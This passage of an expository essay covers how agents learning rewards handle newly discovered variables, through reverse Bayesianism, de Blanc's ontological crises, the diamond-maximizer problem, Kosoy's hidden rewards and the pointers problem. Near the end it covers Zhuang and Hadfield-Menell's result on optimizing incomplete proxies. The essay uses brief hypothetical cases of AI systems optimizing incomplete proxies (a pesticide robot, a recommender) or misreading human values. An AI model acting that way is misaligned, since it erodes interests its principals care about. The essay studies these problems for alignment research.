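Past states have no value for the new variable, and the agent treats them as failing any test on it, which can mislead it. In the four seasons with the expert, the farmer had two good harvests before she learned about bad press, one worth 10 and one worth −5. A test for bad press would send both down the "no" branch, although the second had bad press. The constraint solver of the one-shot version leaves the old values open, but it can't determine which of the two harvests had bad press, so it could start with a reward function in which bad press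 raises the reward. One good harvest in which the farmer sees whether there was bad press is enough to correct this.

In a sequential problem, the agent also estimates the *value* of each state, which is the total reward it expects from that state onwards. Innes and Lascarides leave these estimates unchanged after a discovery, because they think the true values are more likely to be close to the old estimates than to arbitrary new ones. This default is easy to defend for an estimate that later data will correct, but harder as a view about what someone wants.

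The farm shows how the correction works. Suppose the farmer counts each season's reward at 80 per cent of the previous season's. She sprays every year and expects 9 each time, so she values the future at $9/(1-0.8) = 45$. A good yield is then worth $10 + 0.8 \times 45 = 46$, and right after the discovery she gives it this value with or without bad press. Once she has learned that bad press lowers the reward by 15 and follows spraying 40 per cent of the time, she updates her values one step ahead:

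$$\text{spray: } 3 + 0.8 \times 45 = 39, \qquad \text{don't spray: } 6 + 0.8 \times 45 = 42.$$

She now makes the right choice after one update, even though 42 is far above the correct value of $6/0.2 = 30$. The excess is the same for both actions, so it doesn't affect the comparison. It shrinks by a fifth with each update, to about 1.6 after ten updates.

### The simulations

Innes and Lascarides tested the sequential version on two standard problems and the one-shot version on random ones:

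| Problem | Variables | Actions | Length of a run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee Robot | 6 | 4 | 1,000 steps | 50 |
| Factory | 14 | 14 | 10,000 steps | 20 |
| Random one-shot problems | 12, 24 or 36, including action variables | Combinations of the action variables | 5,000 trials | 100 |

Coffee Robot has 256 combinations of state and action, and Factory has 774,144. The coffee robot initially knew only how to move and whether its owner had coffee. The factory agent knew how to bolt, glue and drill (two kinds), and whether the widgets were connected. In the one-shot problems, the agent began with one action variable and one outcome, which it took to be the whole scope of its reward.

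All the learning agents chose at random a tenth of the time. The researchers compared the default agent with one that started again after each discovery, one that followed the best policy from the beginning apart from the same random choices, and one that always chose at random. They plotted a running total of rewards in which each step reduced the weight of earlier rewards by 1 per cent. A reward loses half its weight in about 69 steps, so the curves mostly show each agent's recent performance.

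In all these problems, the default agent ended up close to the agent that knew the best policy. The agent that started again after each discovery also learned good behaviour, but more slowly. The one-shot experiments gave similar results at all three sizes, though the agents differed most clearly at 36 variables.

Innes and Lascarides also tried dropping the requirement that every variable affect the reward, directly or through other variables. This made less difference than they expected. They suspect that the agent finds the strong causes anyway, and that the actions it leaves unconnected have little effect on the best policy.

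Both 2019 papers give their results as curves, so it is hard to say how large the gain from keeping old beliefs was. Innes and colleagues had earlier given figures for ten random one-shot problems, each with 21 two-valued variables. These are the final policy errors, averaged over 100 runs, on the problems where the default agent did best and worst:

| Agent | Best problem | Worst problem |
|---|---|---|
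| Keeps old beliefs (default) | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Starts again after each discovery | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Never adds a variable | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Knows all the variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Keeping old beliefs clearly improved the final policy, but it didn't increase the total reward on the best problem. There, the default agent, which kept its beliefs, collected 70,043 and the agent that started again collected 70,079, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The default agent also discovered more variables, 19 on average compared with 17, because its sharper beliefs led it to ask the expert more often what a variable affects. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra questions.

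The agent that knew all the variables from the start had the smallest errors, but often took three to eight times as long to run. It had to consider a huge number of causal structures before it had the data to rule any out.

None of the experiments compared the default agent with one that estimated the missing values, so the case against that method rests on the argument about computing time. The experts were all simulated, so the results don't show how the agent would perform with a human expert.

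### Patient and impatient experts

In Coffee Robot, Innes and Lascarides compared experts who tolerated losses of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. With the most tolerant expert, the robot's final policy was slightly worse because it never learned about umbrellas, but this hardly affected its reward. In Factory, where there was more to discover, tolerance had a larger effect on how quickly the agent learned.

In the one-shot problems, where the expert's tolerance was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, agents with more tolerant experts took longer to learn and ended with worse policies. The expert was satisfied with their early policies, so he never mentioned the last few actions that would have improved them a little.

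The 2018 experiments suggest the opposite. An expert with very little tolerance sent up to 15 times as many messages as the default one, and on the best problem the agent's total reward fell from 70,043 to 48,726. The agent's policy improved faster at the beginning but ended up worse, with an error of 0.51 instead of 0.34. Every message took the place of a trial, so an agent that received constant advice had fewer chances to earn rewards or learn from its own actions. How patient an expert should be therefore depends on what the agent gives up to receive advice, which the 2019 experiments didn't investigate.

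### Reverse Bayesianism

Innes and Lascarides compare their problem with reverse Bayesianism, a theory by the economists Karni and Vierø. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out possibilities, and the probabilities of the rest keep their ratios. *Reverse Bayesianism* (working paper 2010, journal article 2013) also keeps the ratios among the original possibilities when new ones are added.

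In their theory, a state specifies what consequence each act would have. A farmer with two acts (spray or don't) and two consequences (good or poor yield) has $2^2 = 4$ states. If she discovers a third consequence, she has $3^2 = 9$. The four old states are still among them, and for any two of these, $s$ and $s'$,

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s)}{P_{\text{new}}(s')} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(s)}{P_{\text{old}}(s')}.$$

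If she discovers a third act instead, she has $2^3 = 8$ states, because each old state splits in two according to what the new act would do. The ratio then holds between the total probabilities of these pairs of new states.

Karni and Vierø derive these rules from assumptions about choice. The main assumption for new consequences is that the discovery doesn't change how an agent ranks two acts that have the same outcomes in all the new states. An agent that satisfies this assumption and the usual axioms of expected utility, and whose ranking of familiar gambles doesn't change, must keep the old probability ratios.

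The parent-set rule has the same property. In the example, the odds of insects against no parents are $0.63/0.27 = 0.7/0.3$, or 7 to 3. They are also 7 to 3 if "insects" covers both sets that include insects ($0.63 + 0.07$) and "no parents" covers the other two ($0.27 + 0.03$). The one-shot version departs slightly from this property because it mixes in 1 per cent of the original prior, which lowers the first ratio from 2.33 to about 2.27. The rule applies to hypotheses about causes, whereas Karni and Vierø's theory applies to what would happen under each act.

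Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability the new possibilities should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities either. Innes and Lascarides settle the amount by choosing $\rho$, while Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, assume that the outcomes of different acts are independent. Suppose an agent learns that an act has probability $\delta$ of producing a consequence the agent had thought impossible for that act. Under independence, every old state keeps $1-\delta$ of its probability, and the new states share $\delta$ in proportion to the probabilities of the old states they correspond to. With $\rho$ in place of $\delta$, this looks just like the rule for parent sets, which also treats whether $Z$ is a cause as independent of the other causes.

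That independence assumption can be wrong. Suppose insects lower the yield only by infesting the crop. Once the farmer can observe infestation, the correct set of parents is infestation alone. But the rule gives that set 0.03 and gives insects alone 0.63, 21 times as much. If the evidence from each new season favoured the correct set by a factor of 1.2, she would need 17 seasons to make up the difference. A person who knew what the word "infestation" meant would probably change her mind as soon as she heard it.

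### When the old ratio should change

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson deny that reverse Bayesianism is a general requirement of rationality. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues against a general version that Richard Bradley defends, and thinks no plausible restriction of the principle would give the right results.

An invented example shows how the old ratio can go wrong. The farmer's neighbours have stopped greeting her, and she wonders whether they envy her harvests. Before this happened, she gave envy a probability of 0.2. She thinks envious neighbours would stop greeting her with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.1. The odds of envy are therefore $0.2 \times 0.8$ to $0.8 \times 0.1$, or 2 to 1.

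Then it occurs to her that the local paper may have printed something about her spraying. She gives this an even chance, whether or not the neighbours are envious, and thinks that after such an article, they would stop greeting her with probability 0.9 in either case. The possibilities that fit the neighbours' silence now have these weights:

| | No article | Article | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ | $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ | 0.17 |
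| Not envious | $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.04$ | $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.36$ | 0.40 |

The probability of envy falls from 0.67 to $0.17/0.57 \approx 0.30$. This seems reasonable, since her only evidence of envy was a silence that she can now explain another way. If she kept the odds at 2 to 1, she would go on suspecting her neighbours for no good reason.

The odds are still 2 to 1 in the column without an article, so whether the example violates reverse Bayesianism depends on what her old hypothesis becomes. If "they are envious" now means "they are envious and there was no article", the ratio stays the same. If it covers both columns, as the words suggest, the ratio changes. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to Mahtani broadly along these lines. He separates revising what an agent can think about from extending its beliefs to the new possibilities,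 and argues that we need a theory of the revision before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the extension.

Mahtani herself proposes looking at an agent's dispositions towards possibilities it hasn't thought of. Perhaps the farmer was always disposed to blame an article rather than envy if the idea came up. This resembles the view that the farmer already minded bad press before she had heard of it, and it is just as hard to check.

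In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that no special rule is needed, because orthodox Bayesianism can already describe growing awareness as an increase in the ability to tell possibilities apart. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew examines whether the standard arguments for Bayesian updating also yield a rule for growing awareness. He finds that arguments that support the same rule for new evidence do not all support the same rule for growing awareness.

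Chakravarty and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and others in which people's behaviour was consistent with reverse Bayesianism. They also cite Chambers and Hayashi's criticism that the theory doesn't make unique predictions about observable choices when someone discovers a new consequence.

The result also depends on when the agent applies the rule. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that beliefs after a discovery can reflect ordinary updating as well as the new possibilities. The farmer can separate the two by starting from her beliefs before the neighbours fell silent. The odds of envy were then 1 to 4, and adding the possibility of an article leaves them unchanged. If she then updates on the silence, she gets 0.17 to 0.40, the answer that seemed right.

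To reconsider its conclusions after discovering a new variable, an agent has to remember the evidence behind them. Innes and Lascarides's agent discards its old seasons and keeps only its conclusions, so it has to wait for new seasons to correct any conclusion it reached only because the variable was missing.

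## Whether the objective is still the same after the discovery

The farmer can correct her beliefs about insects or pesticide by observing new seasons. But when she learns about bad press, she changes her reward function as well as her beliefs. Whether she is still pursuing the same goal depends on how the new variable relates to what she already valued, and on whose reward it is.

### Correcting, dividing and adding

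On the small farm, the true scope included bad press from the start. Spraying was worth 3 and not spraying was worth 6 before the farmer had heard of bad press, so she corrects an error when she gives up pesticide. If her reward is a landlord's bonus or another person's satisfaction, her goal was always to earn the bonus or satisfy that person, and only her model of what the reward depends on has improved. The same is true if her reward is her own satisfaction and bad press had always lowered it. She has a new goal only if she began to mind bad press when she discovered it.

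A discovery can also divide something the agent already valued. Leaving bad press aside, suppose the farmer finds out that a good yield can consist of plump grain, which makes malt, or thin grain, which is fit only for animal feed. If she sprays, she gets a good yield of plump grain with probability 0.3 and of thin grain with probability 0.6. If she doesn't, she gets a good yield with probability 0.6, and it is always plump. Let plump grain keep the old value of 10, and let $v$ be the value of a good yield of thin grain. Then

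$$\text{spray: } 3 + 0.6v, \qquad \text{don't spray: } 6,$$

so she should spray only if $v$ is above 5. Her old objective gave 10 to any good yield. If the landlord's secret formula distinguishes the two kinds of grain, she was simply wrong about it. If he wrote "good yield" without knowing that there were two kinds, the formula still gives 10 for both, but he may not want that, and he may never have had a more specific wish. Choosing $v$ is then partly a decision about the goal.

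A newly discovered variable may also have nothing to do with the agent's old objective. Suppose a farmer learns that a dealer ships her barley abroad to feed racehorses, which have never affected her reward. If she starts to care about the horses, she adds something to her objective, and it would be odd to say that she was mistaken before. If her reward is a bonus from her landlord, she can ignore the horses, because his formula has no term for them. But a program that works for her can't safely ignore them, because she might care about the horses once she heard about them.

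An agent that receives a reward after each harvest can learn $v$ from a single good yield of thin grain. If programmers instead wrote the agent's utility function in advance, the agent receives no reward that could correct the value it assigns to thin grain, and that value becomes part of its goal.

### Translating a utility function into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a problem for an agent whose utility function is defined in terms of its ontology, the terms in which it describes the world. If the agent changes its ontology, it faces an "ontological crisis". For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, leaving its utility function with nothing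 to apply to.

De Blanc proposes a translation for models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. A table $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1) must have the same actions and readings.

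The translation uses a map $\phi$ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state $j$ is then the average

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U_0(i).$$

If a new state goes half to an old state worth 4 and half to one worth 10, it is worth 7.

The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels their states, and models with nearly the same structure should match almost exactly. To find it, de Blanc adds a second map in the other direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be a true inverse. One can then start from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. With the same test in the other direction, and with matching sensor readings, the conditions are

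$$\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi \approx T_1^x, \quad \phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1} \approx T_0^x, \quad A_0\phi \approx A_1, \quad A_1\phi^{-1} \approx A_0.$$

De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum p \ln(p/q)$, where $p$ is the model's own distribution and $q$ the approximation. It is zero if they agree and infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. The best maps minimize the total. (The printed formula for this total has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, so the tables generally can't be multiplied. The conditions above follow the paper's text.)

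His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several local optima, and the best result of ten runs was this map, shown with the utilities it gives for his goal and for an invented goal that values the old cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3:

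| New cell | Old cell | Utility, de Blanc's goal | Utility, invented goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect, because of the sensor readings. Only old cell 4 gives the reading "right end", so a map that sent new cell 5 entirely to other old cells would have an infinite mismatch. But the old utility function fits two different goals, standing at the right end and standing three steps from the left end, which are the same place in a corridor of four cells. De Blanc mentions the cell one step short of the right end as an answer that stretches plausibility a bit, but it is the correct answer for an agent that wanted to be three steps from the left end.

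The invented goal has a similar problem. A step to the right is worth 1 near either end but 0.5 in the middle. An agent that simply wanted to be as far right as possible would probably prefer equal steps of 0.75, but the method has no rule that favours them.

De Blanc notes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old states, which return to the same cell with a probability of at least 0.85. But the middle cell of the new corridor returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28. Some loss is unavoidable, since four cells can't carry all the information about five.

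The method also can't correct a mistaken objective. Suppose the farmer's new model includes bad press but she still sees only her yield. The best map then sends each season to the old season with the same yield, so a good yield with bad press keeps its value of 10 and she continues spraying. This isn't a flaw if the old utility function was correct within the old model, as de Blanc assumes. He calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models. He also leaves open what to do when an agent gets new sensors, as the farmer does once she can recognize bad press.

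### An agent that makes diamonds

In the corridor, each old cell has a fairly clear counterpart. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, poses the harder problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it has a crisp physical definition, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others.

The wiki entry *ontology identification* explains why this is still difficult. It starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could predict its sensory inputs and rewards. A program might predict the view from a webcam perfectly without containing anything a programmer could recognize as a carbon atom. The entry therefore describes a restricted agent, AIXI-atomic, that considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms. Each carbon atom has the label 6, and the utility function counts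 the 6s bonded to four other 6s.

The real universe isn't made of classical atoms, so none of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses describes it directly. When experiments reveal nuclear and quantum physics, the simplest explanation left to the agent is a giant computer, itself made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside that computer and gives no value to the diamonds in our world. It fails to do what its programmers wanted because its objective has stayed the same.

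Common sense suggests redefining a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. This would include carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12 but has two more neutrons and is slightly heavier. The old definition didn't refer to neutrons, so it can't determine whether carbon-14 counts, much as "good yield" didn't determine the value of thin grain.

Few people would mind how the agent classified carbon-14, but the entry gives an analogous case in which the classification matters. Someone who cares about persons, and knows of only humans and rocks, can easily tell which of them to care about. If she then redefines a person in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, she might think she is only updating her biology, but the new definition also determines how much she should care about chimpanzees.

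The agent could ask its programmers, but if it also defines programmers as things made of classical carbon atoms, it may be unable to find any. The entry also suggests giving the agent descriptions at several levels, so that it thinks about wings when it designs aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. Its goal could then refer to diamond at the higher level even as its account of atoms changed. When the entry was written, nobody had worked out how to do probability theory with such descriptions. The entry also claims there are no candidate formulas for redefining the terms of a utility function. De Blanc's method looks like one, though it works only for small models.

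An agent would probably face this problem long before it discovered new physics, because it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. The answer may also be less obvious than it is for carbon. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers on the subject for usually choosing examples where it is fairly clear how people would want to resolve the crisis, and describes an example where its author doesn't know.

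### Keeping or extending the old values

The simplest response to a new variable is to be indifferent to it. Innes and Lascarides's agent starts out indifferent, and later rewards can correct this. Without such rewards, the agent will give up any amount of something it doesn't value for a tiny gain in something it does. If the farmer gave bad press a weight of zero, she would accept certain bad press for a one per cent higher chance of a good yield.

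*Extension & Universality* proposes more broadly that new concepts should extend old ones that work well without overturning them. When an agent adds variables, its values for the old ones should stay the same, and so should its best decision. The paper's example is a statistical model that predicts exam scores from demographic data. Adding a variable may reduce the prediction errors, but the goal is still to keep them small.

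The farmer's case shows a problem with this principle. Adding bad press with its true weight changes her best decision from spraying to not spraying, so under the principle she should refuse the new variable. The exam example avoids this problem because its goal, accurate prediction, doesn't depend on which variables are in the model. A farmer whose goal is a high bonus can likewise add bad press to her model of the bonus without changing her goal. The proposal is also unfinished, and its author says only that it may contain a conjecture.

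An agent could instead use any model for prediction but evaluate outcomes only in its original terms. De Blanc's translation works this way, since it derives a new state's value entirely from the values of old states. The agent then can't value a distinction that its original terms don't make, so the farmer would always treat thin and plump grain alike. AIXI needs no translation because its goal is defined on its inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc objects that a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes the agent's designers want, and that the agent may manipulate the signal.

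A fourth approach is to choose the simplest or smoothest extension of the old values. Thin grain might be worth 10 under the simplest rule, which avoids a new distinction, and 4 under a rule that follows market prices and seems equally sensible. She should spray if the value is 10 but not if it is 4, so whoever picks the rule is making part of the value judgement.

A program that learns what a person wants has to fill the gap by predicting the rest of the person's values from a limited sample, because people care about far more than their actions can show. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. *implications of automated ontology identification* raises a puzzle about this. Suppose a program could extend human concepts correctly from a finite set of answers to factual questions, and that doing so required an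 understanding of human values. The answers contain no information about values, so it is unclear where that information came from. One reader replied that it came from assuming there was a true boundary to find. That assumption may be false if people have no settled view about thin grain or chimpanzees.

### Rewards that the agent doesn't perceive

Kosoy tries to avoid translation by defining rewards that apply to every model from the start. These rewards can depend on things the agent doesn't perceive. Her example is Alice in Dominica, who donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa and will probably never see the result.

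Some hidden rewards can't be learned. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent has two actions, one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The agent doesn't know which is which, and it observes the same thing whichever action it takes. If it starts out considering both possibilities equally likely, its expected reward stays at 0.5 per step forever, while an agent that knew the right action would get 1.

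Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of everything the agent would observe after every possible sequence of actions. Two situations with the same probabilities throughout count as one state. The reward must change continuously with these probabilities and satisfy

$$R(p\mu + (1-p)\nu) = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\nu)$$

for any two instrumental states $\mu$ and $\nu$. In words, if the agent can't distinguish a situation from a coin toss between two others, its reward is the average of theirs.

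Kosoy proves that for every such reward there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose result equals the reward on average. The result estimates the reward of the state before the experiment began, because the experiment may change that state. She imagines a paperclip maker that operates machinery inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets it see the metal but makes the machines jerk and ruin whatever they were shaping. It can check its work now and then, but it must keep the shutter closed most of the time to make paperclips.

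A later framework, *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024), starts from the similar point that an agent can't always observe its reward. For example, the agent may have to ask a human to supervise it.

What the farmer would read if she opened the newspaper is part of the instrumental state, even if she has never thought about newspapers. Any new theory she adopts will predict what she would observe, so a reward defined on those observations still applies. Writing down such a reward is hard because there are usually many ways to extend a reward defined on one model to all instrumental states. Kosoy considers the extension with the smallest slope, which usually isn't unique, and the one with the shortest description, but leaves the choice to future research. She doesn't know whether de Blanc's translation would give a reward of the right kind.

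Her approach also has trouble with the agent's own destruction. A bodyguard robot should sometimes block a bullet even if this destroys it. If a destroyed robot always gets the same blank observation, all the futures in which it is destroyed are one instrumental state. That state has the same reward whether the person lives or dies, so the robot has no reason to make sure its sacrifice saves the person.

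### Values that depend on a person's own model

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that it is hard even to say what a person's values are about. He models a person as an agent with a causal model of the world who maximizes expected utility. Most variables in the model are *latent*, meaning the agent infers them instead of observing them. The farmer sees patches of colour, but she cares about barley, dogs and her neighbours' feelings. She wants her neighbours to be content, not just to look content. She may also care about people she will never meet, and her choices can't show how much she values their happiness if nothing she does affects them.

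An AI that learns what people value only from their reactions could get it badly wrong. Wentworth imagines one that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of the worlds contain mass killings, but people notice the killings only when the pictures include news coverage. The AI may conclude that people prefer killings that stay out of the news. It could ask people to rank its possible actions instead, but they may be unable to predict the consequences, or may even lack the concepts to describe them. A premodern farmer, for example, had no concept of genetic engineering.

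The AI therefore has to find out what, if anything, her latent variables correspond to in the world. This seems possible for trees, because examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model might recognize the pattern. But someone may value the happiness of ghosts, which may not correspond to anything. The AI's predictions may be wrong if it uses her model of the world, but a better model may not contain some of the variables her values depend on.

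A discovery can therefore remove something from an objective, which can't happen in the models of Innes and Lascarides. Suppose a farmer always leaves her last sheaf of barley standing to please the spirit of the field. An assistant that knows there is no such spirit might harvest the sheaf, thinking that leaving it benefits nobody. But the farmer might want to keep the custom even if she stopped believing in the spirit. Her behaviour so far doesn't show whether she would, so the assistant would have to ask her.

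### Preferences that follow from properties

Most of these proposals try to preserve an objective through a change of model. In *Where do preferences come from?!*, Dietrich and List (2010) allow preferences to change and look for something more stable behind them. In their theory, an agent's preferences depend on its *motivational state* $M$, the set of properties of the options that currently motivate it. A *weighing relation* ranks combinations of properties, and the agent prefers option $x$ to option $y$ if $x$'s motivating properties rank above $y$'s.

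The farm's reward function gives a weighing relation for two properties, good yield and bad press. From best to worst, it ranks good yield alone (10), neither property (0), both (−5) and bad press alone (−15). Adding bad press to her motivational state changes her ranking of the four kinds of season:

| Season | Rank if only yield motivates her | Rank if yield and press motivate her |
|---|---|---|
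| Good yield, no bad press | 1st equal | 1st |
| Good yield, bad press | 1st equal | 3rd |
| Poor yield, no bad press | 3rd equal | 2nd |
| Poor yield, bad press | 3rd equal | 4th |

She used to prefer a good yield with bad press to a poor yield with no bad press, and now she prefers the reverse. Her weighing relation hasn't changed, so on this view she is the same agent with the same underlying standards.

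Two axioms lead to this structure. First, the agent must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, if a new motivating property belongs to neither of two options, it must not change the agent's preference between them. The farmer satisfies the second axiom because she still prefers a good yield to a poor one when there is no bad press in either case. Dietrich and List prove that agents who satisfy both axioms have a single weighing relation if the properties common to any two possible motivational states also form a possible motivational state. Without this condition, a property could count for an option in one state and against it in another.

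Economists might say that the farmer's basic preferences never change and that she only learns new facts. Dietrich and List reply that she would then have needed a probability for every relevant outcome in advance, so she couldn't have been unaware of any of them. Learning facts also tends to be irreversible, while motivation can come and go. Someone fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects that being inside would make the attractions of wine vivid to him and reverse his preference. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2009) describes options as points in a space with many dimensions, only some of which shape preferences. A motivating dimension is much like a variable in the agent's scope.

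The theory requires a weighing relation that covers bad press before she has heard of it. If we interpret the relation as a disposition to prefer some combinations of properties to others, it is unclear whether she had a definite disposition before the discovery. Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain which properties motivate people and when. Their model also leaves out uncertainty, so it applies to the four kinds of season but not yet to the choice of whether to spray.

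### Whether the order of discoveries matters

If the true reward is fixed and the agent eventually learns all of it, the order of its discoveries doesn't affect the final objective. But that order can affect where learning stops, because a tolerant expert may say nothing more once the agent's early discoveries have made its policy good enough.

In Dietrich and List's theory, preferences depend only on which properties motivate the agent now. A farmer who learns about bad press before racehorses therefore ends up with the same ranking as one who learns about them in the opposite order, provided the same properties end up motivating both. But attention to one property can crowd out another, so an agent that focuses too much on money may overlook the good an action does for others. If an early discovery takes up the farmer's attention in this way, a later one may never motivate her.

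If new variables shouldn't change the best decision, an agent's final objective can depend on the order in which it discovers them. Suppose that spraying also keeps ticks off the farmer's dog, which is worth 4 to her, and that she adds a variable only if her best decision stays the same. If she discovers the ticks first, the value of spraying rises from 9 to 13. Bad press then lowers it to 7, still above the alternative's 6, so she adds both variables. If she discovers bad press first, it would lower the value of spraying to 3, so she rejects it, then adds the ticks and values spraying at 13. She sprays in both cases, but with different objectives. If the chance of bad press then rises from 0.4 to 0.5, she stops spraying if she added both variables, because its value falls to $13 - 7.5 = 5.5$, but continues if she rejected bad press.

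The order in which an agent makes discoveries can also affect how it divides its values. Suppose a woman gives a total weight of 12 to her neighbours' interests and splits it equally whenever she discovers that a group consists of two kinds of people. If she first separates villagers from farmers, the villagers get 6 and keep it when she later separates dairy farmers from sheep farmers. If she first separates the dairy farmers from everyone else, the villagers share the other 6 with the sheep farmers and end up with 3. Dividing the weight in proportion to the number of people in each group would give the same result in either order.

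Repeated translation can also lose information. Suppose an agent adopts a model that merges two states worth 1 and 2 into one state worth 1.5, then returns to a model that separates them. If it translates utility from each model to the next, both states are now worth 1.5. De Blanc suggests that designers define utility on one original model and translate it from there to all the others before they turn the agent on. A distinction lost in one model then doesn't affect the others, and the order in which the agent adopts them makes no difference. However, the agent stays tied to the values its designers gave the original model.

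## Acting while the scope may be incomplete

Until the farmer discovers the missing variable, she still has to decide every season whether to spray. On the small farm, a wrong decision loses her 3 per season on average, and she can't lose more because spraying is the only mistake she can make. An agent with more control over its surroundings can do far more harm with the same incomplete reward.

### How an agent uses up what its reward leaves out

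Suppose a robot decides how many litres of pesticide to put on each field. Each litre adds half as much to the value of the crop as the one before. Each litre also loses the farmer 1.5 in goodwill from her neighbours, which she cares about but left out of the robot's reward:

| Litres | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's reward (crop) | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.75 | 7.88 |
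| Goodwill | −1.5 | −3 | −4.5 | −6 | −7.5 | −9 |
| Farmer's total | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | −1.12 |

Two litres would be best for the farmer, but the robot keeps spraying because its reward keeps rising. The robot can never gain more than 8 in total, while the loss of goodwill has no limit. After 20 litres, the farmer is 22 worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that this happens under fairly general conditions. In their model, a state has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and $C$ also rises with each attribute, so when $C(s) = 0$, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The robot gets a *proxy*, a reward that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, and raises it as far as it can. In the pesticide example, $L$ is 2 and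 $J$ is 1.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum. If any goodwill were left, the robot could trade a little of it for a slightly better crop, so the state wouldn't be final.

The minimum may be tolerable, so this theorem alone doesn't predict a disaster. Their second theorem does, under a condition on the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}.$$

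If this set is bounded for every $u$, then pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the state impossible or gives the person utility below $u$. Optimizing any incomplete proxy then eventually brings the person's utility below any given level, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is unbounded for some $u$, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this loss is not inevitable.

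The condition usually holds when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is roughly how much utility the person gains when the robot spends one more unit of resources on that attribute. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, then at some point more of it is no longer worth the sacrifice elsewhere. (Their proof also requires $U$ and $C$ to be sums with a separate term for each attribute, and the resources needed per unit of an attribute to stay above some positive minimum.) If every litre added 4 to the crop however much the robot had already used, the farmer would gain 2.5 per litre forever, and leaving out goodwill would do no harm.

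The paper's example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. For illustration, suppose that revenue and engagement each start at 2, the other two each start at about 6.8, and none can fall below zero. Utility then starts at about 17.6. If a system pursues only revenue and engagement, in equal measure, its early results will look excellent, because utility rises to its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which lowers utility to about 14.1.

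A floor at zero limits the damage in this example. The damage is also limited on the original farm, because bad press there either happens or doesn't. How much an agent can destroy depends on how far the omitted variable can fall, which is hard to judge when nobody has thought of that variable.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups this result with other work on limiting how hard a system optimizes. A limit of two litres would make the robot's incomplete reward harmless to the farmer, but someone would have to know about the goodwill to choose that limit.

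*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that writing a complete reward is routinely impossible, for much the same reasons that contracts between people have gaps. Some gaps are deliberate, because a party who knows about a missing contingency may keep quiet to protect private information, as a pesticide dealer might.

### Remedies in the same model

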